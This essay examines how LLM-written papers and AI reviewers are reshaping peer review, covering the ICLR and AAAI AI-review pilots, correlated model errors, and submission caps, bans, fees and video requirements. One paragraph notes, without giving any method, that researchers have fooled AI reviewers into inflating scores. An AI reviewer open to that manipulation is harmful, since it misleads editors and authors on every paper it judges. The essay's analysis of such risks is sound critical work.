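In 2025, ICLR ran an experiment in which an LLM system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen peer reviews and privately sent suggestions to the reviewers who wrote them. It pointed out vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore it. About 27% of them revised their reports, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. Their reports grew by an average of 80 words, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions about papers whose reviews had received feedback.

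The 80-word figure covers only reviewers who made changes, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The longer discussions are better evidence of an effect, because the feedback was assigned at random. But longer discussions aren't necessarily better, and nobody knows which papers deserved to get in, so the experiment couldn't test whether the conference chose better papers. The experiment's main attraction is that people still did the reviewing, which is also why it saved them no time.

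In 2026 the AAAI conference went further and gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. The AI reviews included no scores. The system produced them all in less than a day. Human reviewers would need about 138,000 hours to write that many, at the six hours per review that Aczel and colleagues assume. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several points, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research.

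This result fits the Google researchers' experience with the cryptography preprint. But AAAI had no control group, because every paper got an AI review. So the pilot can't show whether decisions improved or whether human reviewers put in less effort knowing that an AI would also read the paper. Authors may also view a review more favourably when it can't lower their score.

The Organization Science editors and AAAI's participants seem to disagree about whether AI reviews are any good, but they were judging different uses of AI. AAAI built a system for reviewing papers and ran it in several stages, while the journal's reviewers presumably used whatever chatbot they had, often without telling anyone. A tool that does well in a careful trial can still produce poor reviews when a tired volunteer uses it to meet a deadline.

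### When many reviewers are one model

Reviewers make mistakes, and editors ask several people because different people tend to make different ones. If $n$ reviewers each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

With four reviewers whose errors are unrelated and each have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average error is $\sigma^2/4$. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the variance is $0.625\,\sigma^2$, and four reviews are worth only 1.6 independent ones. The 0.5 is an illustration. Nobody seems to know the real correlation for LLM reviews of the same paper, though the narrow range of topics at *Organization Science* suggests that it is higher than for human reviewers.

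This may already affect some papers. If 21% of reviews are AI-written and spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews has about a 20% chance of getting at least two. The area chair who weighs the reports might take their agreement as confirmation.

The people who certified the Riemann proof dealt with the same problem by using checkers written by different authors in different programming languages, so that a bug in one was unlikely to be in the others. Conferences could likewise use models from several companies, but that would help less because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

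A shared model would also change what happens after a rejection. At present an author can send the paper elsewhere and hope for reviewers with different tastes, which wastes a lot of reviewing but gives unusual papers several chances. If every journal consulted the same model, a weak paper would get the same criticism everywhere and its author might give up sooner, which would relieve reviewers. But an original paper that the model undervalued would lose the chance of a better review elsewhere.

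Researchers have also fooled AI reviewers into rating papers more highly than they deserved, and authors have an obvious motive to try the same. Human reviewers can be fooled too, but usually one at a time, whereas a weakness in a widely used model affects every paper it reviews. A proof checker is much harder to fool because its result doesn't depend on how convincing an argument sounds. When someone finds a bug in one, its developers can fix it and recheck the old proofs.

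### Does a person have to decide?

The kernels of proof assistants are more reliable than any referee at checking whether a formal proof is valid. A journal that sent a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis to three people to check line by line would be wasting their time. It would still need people to judge whether the paper explains the proof and gives proper credit.

The case for human decisions is strongest in judging the importance of work. No outside standard for importance exists, so developers can only test a model's verdicts against people's past choices. A model that learns from those choices will probably favour work that resembles what succeeded before, as the LLM judge in Robin tended to favour widely studied drugs. Authors can also ask an editor to explain a decision and hold the journal responsible for it.

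ICLR's reviewers now agree so little about the same paper that an AI reviewer doesn't have to be very good to match an individual human one. This is a reason to add an AI opinion where human ones are scarce, but a weaker reason to let software decide alone. Agreement with reviewers who barely agree with one another is weak evidence of whether a paper is good, and the software would make the same mistakes on thousands of papers.

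People can stay in charge only if they have time to disagree with the software. *Organization Science* has roughly doubled its active senior editors, from about 30 to about 60, and some of its deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Gartenberg and colleagues fear that the best reviewers and editors will eventually withdraw, leaving AI reviewers to assess papers that AI wrote. This could happen at a journal without anyone choosing it, if overloaded editors began to approve whatever the software recommended.

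## Which rules could limit the flood, and at whose cost?

Submissions have kept rising under every new rule for which there are figures. But most of the rules are less than a year old, and some may help moderators and reviewers even if submissions keep rising. The best rules burden careless authors much more than careful ones. Fees and some caps instead burden newcomers and people without money the most.

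### Caps on submissions

arXiv argues that before AI, there was a limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so its moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far too many. On 1 October 2026 it replaced the moderators' discretion with a fixed limit of two submissions a month. Since 2024 it has also allowed only three submissions in progress at once, according to 闻乐. Avasthi reports that a rejected submission counts towards the monthly limit, but one that its author withdraws before it goes public does not. Boboris, who announced the monthly limit for arXiv, calls it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. About 300 volunteers moderate submissions, according to Cutts (2026) in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. That works out to about 135 submissions each in September, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets.

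STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has also set a cap, as have the machine-learning conference ICLR and the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART).

| Venue | Limit per person | Whose papers count |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two submissions a month, three in progress | The person who submits |
| STOC 2027 | Five papers | Every author |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, and only one on which no author is qualified to review | Every author |
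| JPART | Three papers a year, or two if editors desk-reject both | Every author |

None of these caps has visibly slowed the growth. arXiv set a record in October, the first month of its limit, but one month is little evidence. The cap could still help by shortening the wait for moderation, even if the total keeps growing. arXiv's Thomas Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault that a small share of authors takes up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers can wait for days or weeks.

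When STOC explained its policies, it predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. In early November its public list had 1,665. The five-paper limit didn't keep submissions near their old level, but this doesn't show that STOC's rules failed, because submissions to two other theory conferences with earlier deadlines, SODA and ITCS, had already grown by 50% and 66%.

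A limit of 20 papers per author would probably affect hardly anyone, since fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 to ICLR's 2026 conference. The one-paper rule could affect more people. ICLR reports that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author who was qualified to review, and that about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. The rule would therefore have applied to at most 8% of all submissions, and it would have removed fewer, since each author could have kept one. By STOC's count, ICLR's submissions then tripled to 60,000 for 2027.

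The papers limited by the one-paper rule are weaker on average. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the 2026 papers that had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. But ICLR's organisers say that many of these papers were excellent. They also expect the rule to hurt established researchers from other fields, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that careless reviewers turned down. Some senior people may start becoming co-authors in name only, for money or for free, and ICLR has asked anyone who hears of this to report it.

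A cap burdens different people depending on which authors it counts. arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects them to. Avasthi points out that paper mills can do the same, while a student posting thesis chapters or a small laboratory with three finished papers has to wait. JPART prevents such turn-taking by counting a paper against every author. But a professor can then be on only three papers a year, so if the professor writes separate papers with four students, the fourth has to drop the professor's name or submit to another journal. JPART (2026) reports receiving 119 submissions in April 2026, compared with 45 to 50 a month in 2023. Its cap took effect in July, and the journal will review it in June 2027.

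A tight cap could improve papers. In the worked example of Duede and colleagues' model, halving the time spent finding a project and writing it up led the researcher to publish more papers, each less complete. Suppose a cap held the researcher to the old 3.4 papers a year and all the saved time went into optional work. That work would rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 months per paper, and each paper would be 92% complete, up from 78%. The total value would be 18% above the starting point, compared with 43% without a cap, but reviewers would have no extra papers to read, and an engineer who needs the awkward cases would be much better off. arXiv's limit of 24 papers a year is too loose to have this effect. JPART's is tight enough, but authors can send a fourth paper to another journal.

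Submission caps are more of a nuisance than a barrier to working out useful results. Robert Scherrer, who has accumulated many unsolved problems like his cosmic-string formula over his career, could put several solutions into one paper, which would also make them easier to find.

### Gates and bans

In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review elsewhere. An LLM can write a passable literature survey more easily than almost any other kind of paper, because a survey needs no new data or proof. But the rule shifts the checking to journal reviewers, who are also short of time, and in a fast-moving field a survey may be out of date by the time they finish. The rule also delays surveys that connect distant subjects, which someone looking for an application needs.

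Under arXiv's endorsement rule of January 2026, a university email address alone is no longer enough. The rule mainly affects newcomers. A student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can get an endorsement in a day, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. arXiv received just over 30,000 submissions in March and more than 40,000 in September, so other submissions have more than replaced any the rule prevented.

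A third measure, from May 2026, punishes authors who don't check what an LLM wrote for them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that if arXiv finds "incontrovertible evidence" of this, such as an invented reference or a leftover note from the model offering to make changes, the author can't submit for a year. After that, arXiv may require a journal or conference to accept the author's papers first. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition typically ends after three papers.

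Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce this. Thousands of papers a year probably contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. Software can't do the judging either, because the most sensitive reference checker in Badalova and Mayr's test flagged about half of the good references. Sigurðsson says arXiv's tools for finding AI text also go out of date quickly, because models change and authors adapt.

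But the ban may deter careless authors even if arXiv catches few of them. Suppose checking a reference list takes an hour, and a year's ban would be as bad for the author as losing 100 hours of work. Then checking is worthwhile if arXiv catches more than one careless paper in 100. These numbers are guesses, but honest researchers who depend on arXiv probably have even more to lose. A paper mill has much less to lose if it can open another account, so the ban works better alongside the endorsement rule, which makes accounts harder to replace.

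The ban does less harm to useful work than arXiv's other measures, because a careful author can avoid it with an hour's effort. It could still catch people who write in a second language. Physics Today reports that arXiv now requires an English version of every paper, and that only about 1% of submissions are in other languages. An author who relies on an LLM for the English may not notice a stray sentence from it. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, so a co-author who reads English well has good reason to check for such sentences.

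Some journals restrict a type of study instead. Two big publishers refuse papers based only on NHANES, the American health survey used in many template papers. Such a rule is easy to apply, since an editor can see the data source in the abstract. But it also discourages good work on the same data, such as the careful analysis of vitamin D and depression that accounted for diet and access to food. People who produce template papers can also switch to one of the many other datasets.

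Banning AI-written text has proved less attractive. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned it for 2026 but let authors use AI for grammar and fluency if they disclosed it. For 2027, authors may also use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). The change helps people who write in a second language, but disclosure rules have a poor record. Only about 0.1% of papers in one large sample disclosed any AI use. STOC sensibly suggests that every paper include a paragraph on "AI methodology", even if only to say that the authors used none, so that the paragraph doesn't single anyone out.

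### Making authors explain their papers

STOC's most unusual rule targets authors who don't understand their own results. At least one author must appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the hard parts work. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. STOC treated papers without a video by 16 November as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

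This is the kind of test needed under Achim's model, because faking understanding takes much more work than showing it. Someone who understands a proof can record a talk about it in an afternoon, but someone who got the proof from a chatbot has to learn it first, which might take weeks.

An author could get around a video requirement by reading out a script written by an LLM, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Live conversations would be harder to fake. A ten-minute call about each of 1,665 papers would take about 280 hours in total, less than half the time needed to watch every video in full, though arranging the calls across time zones would be tedious. STOC's committee has 99 members, so each would spend about three hours on calls.

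The video rule doesn't block useful elaboration, whether a person or an AI found the proof, as long as an author understands it. It also gives newcomers a chance to show what they know. It is most likely to hurt people who find it hard to speak English on camera. AI can polish their written English but can't give the talk for them, and a nervous or hesitant talk may look like a lack of understanding. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality, and authors can ask the chair for an exception to any rule. Letting people speak in their own language with translated subtitles would help more.

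STOC also made submissions public, with the authors' names on them. Its organisers hope people will hesitate to put their names on work they can't defend. Making papers public also lets reviewers use LLMs without breaking confidentiality. But showing names puts unknown authors at a disadvantage, because reviewers can see who wrote each paper. ICLR hides names during review and reveals them afterwards, even for rejected papers. This keeps much of the deterrent and is fairer to newcomers.

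STOC's submission rules have already conflicted with arXiv's. STOC's call for papers required authors to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline of 2 November, but under arXiv's new cap, one person could have posted at most four papers between 1 October and the deadline. STOC later explained that the organisers will post the papers themselves. FOCS, the other leading theory conference, hasn't settled its rules for 2027. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask researchers what they would change about reviewing and the conference itself, with answers due by 4 January.

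### Fees, pay and reviewing duties

Authors use reviewers' time without paying for it. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* lists submission fees among the options that deserve discussion, without recommending them.

Bergstrom and Gross's model supports charging a submission fee. In their numerical example, halving the cost of submitting raised the share of manuscripts submitted from 55% to 74%. A fee equal to half the old cost would bring the share back to 55%. The journal would then receive about a quarter fewer papers than without the fee, and the missing papers would be those their own authors rated lowest.

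Achim's model gives less support for a flat fee. In it, the extra cost of a large paper over a small one deters weak researchers from imitating strong ones, and a flat fee leaves that difference unchanged because it adds the same amount to both. A fee that rose with a paper's length would make imitation more expensive, but it would also charge researchers for the extra cases and error checks that make a result usable.

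Both models also leave out differences in wealth. A well-funded laboratory can easily pay $100 from a grant, but a student in a poor country may be unable to. The fee would then deter authors who lack money, while the model assumes it deters those who have a low opinion of their own work. Waivers for poorer countries would help, but paper mills could use them too.

A journal could instead take a deposit and return it unless an editor desk-rejects the paper. At *Organization Science*'s desk-rejection rates, a $100 deposit would cost authors an average of $44 per paper if the abstract showed little or no AI text and $70 if AI wrote most of it. Mostly AI-written papers should cost more, but the gap is small. The deposit would also cost teams from outside the main English-speaking countries about $32 more per paper than other teams, whatever their AI score.

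Journals could use fees to pay reviewers. By Aczel and colleagues' estimates, each submission takes 8.4 hours of reviewing. At $50 an hour, reviewers would cost $420 per submission, or $1,400 per published article. Payment might persuade more people to accept invitations to review, but it can't quickly increase the number of experts in a narrow subject. It would also reward people who have an LLM write their reviews, so journals would need some way to check the reviews.

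Journals and conferences can also require authors to review. The same estimates imply 1.4 reviews per submission, so an author who reviewed three papers for every two submitted would more than cover the demand. The burden is no heavier for poor authors than for rich ones. AAAI's 2026 conference expected authors to review, and it found enough reviewers even as submissions doubled. But newcomers may not yet be able to review well, and some papers have only newcomers as authors. A reviewing duty also discourages careless submissions only if reviewing takes effort. Someone who has an LLM write both the paper and the reviews spends almost no effort, and other authors get worse reviews.

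### Three papers for a job

Every rule so far makes it harder to submit a paper but doesn't change why people want so many. Turner (2026), a tenured professor, writes in *What Counts as Impact?* that counting papers was always a poor way to judge researchers and that AI has made it much worse. In November 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty had urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test whether candidates understand the work.

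Something close to this is already common in Europe. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes committees that ask each applicant to attach three papers and judge past work by those. The German and Dutch research funders also look at only a few publications, and Britain's national evaluation of universities works on a similar principle. Huiberts points out that applicants for such jobs need to care only about their best three papers, since any others add nothing. Every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on worked this way, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Applicants who can't tell which kind of committee they face still have some reason to keep their publication lists long.

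The rule takes up committees' time. If 200 people apply with three papers each and someone spends an hour on each paper, the reading takes 600 hours. Reading only the papers of ten shortlisted applicants takes 30 hours, but the committee then has to choose the shortlist some other way, most obviously by counting publications. *Organization Science*'s task force adds that universities often avoid judging quality because they worry about fairness and lawsuits.

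Limiting what committees count helps people with few papers and doesn't penalise anyone for their English. However, the theory faculty's version favours older candidates, who can show three recent works plus everything from before July 2026. Nobody has measured whether the European practice has reduced the number of papers. A change in hiring at theory departments also won't affect hospitals that pay their doctors a bonus for each publication.

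Counting only a researcher's three best papers would also remove a reason to publish useful elaboration. A researcher who has worked out the odd cases of a formula gains nothing from a paper that will never be among their best three, and may not publish the result. Unlike a cap, though, the rule doesn't stop anyone from sharing such work.

### Results that don't need a paper

Much of the work of developing and applying existing results could be useful without becoming a paper. *Organization Science*'s task force asks whether the paper is still the right unit of research. Avasthi wants preprint servers to accept much smaller contributions, such as a figure with its data, a change to a method or an analysis that led nowhere, because another laboratory might use them months before a finished paper appeared. arXiv is moving in the opposite direction and counts "thin papers of narrow scope" among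 its problems.

A database could replace papers like the NHANES ones. A single program could pair every predictor with every condition in the 341 papers that Suchak and colleagues found, and fit a model for each of the roughly 23,300 pairs. At one second per model, it would finish in six and a half hours and produce one table that included every failed test. Anyone could then correct for the number of tests, and a reviewer would have one program to check instead of 341 manuscripts. When the survey released new data, somebody would run the program again. The table would contain only crude associations, so a careful study of one pair would still deserve a paper.

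Mathematics already has something similar in Mathlib, the shared library for Lean. A physics database might hold, for example, the gravitational-wave spectra of many shapes of cosmic string, and accept an entry only if its code runs and its results agree with independent calculations. Without such conditions, a database would fill with junk as easily as a preprint server does.

The other alternative is to store nothing and have an LLM work out each case when somebody needs it. Suppose a result takes $g$ hours to generate, $k$ hours to check and $s$ hours to write up and maintain in a database, and $n$ people will use it. Storing it takes $g+k+s$ hours in total, while regenerating it each time takes $n(g+k)$. Storing is better when

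$$(n-1)(g+k) \;>\; s .$$

If only one person will need the result, the left-hand side is zero and there is no point in storing it. This is probably true of most special cases. GPT-5 proved Timothy Gowers's first lemma in 22 seconds. If checking such a proof takes a quarter of an hour, even ten users would together lose little more than two hours by regenerating it. Brian Spears's fusion model took him about six hours to build and adjust, so for ten users a stored version would save up to 54 hours, minus the time spent maintaining it. As generating results gets faster, checking takes up most of the time, so a database is most useful where checking is slow and needs an expert. When a computer can check the answer in seconds, people may as well regenerate it.

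On-demand results have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The person asking has to know what to ask for, and an engineer who couldn't check the answer would be worse off than with a published table that an expert had checked. On-demand results also give nobody credit. When GPT-5 reproduced Noga Alon's proof without naming him, his paper still existed, so someone could find it. A database can list its contributors, and a job candidate could submit a heavily used one as one of three works, if the committee would count it.
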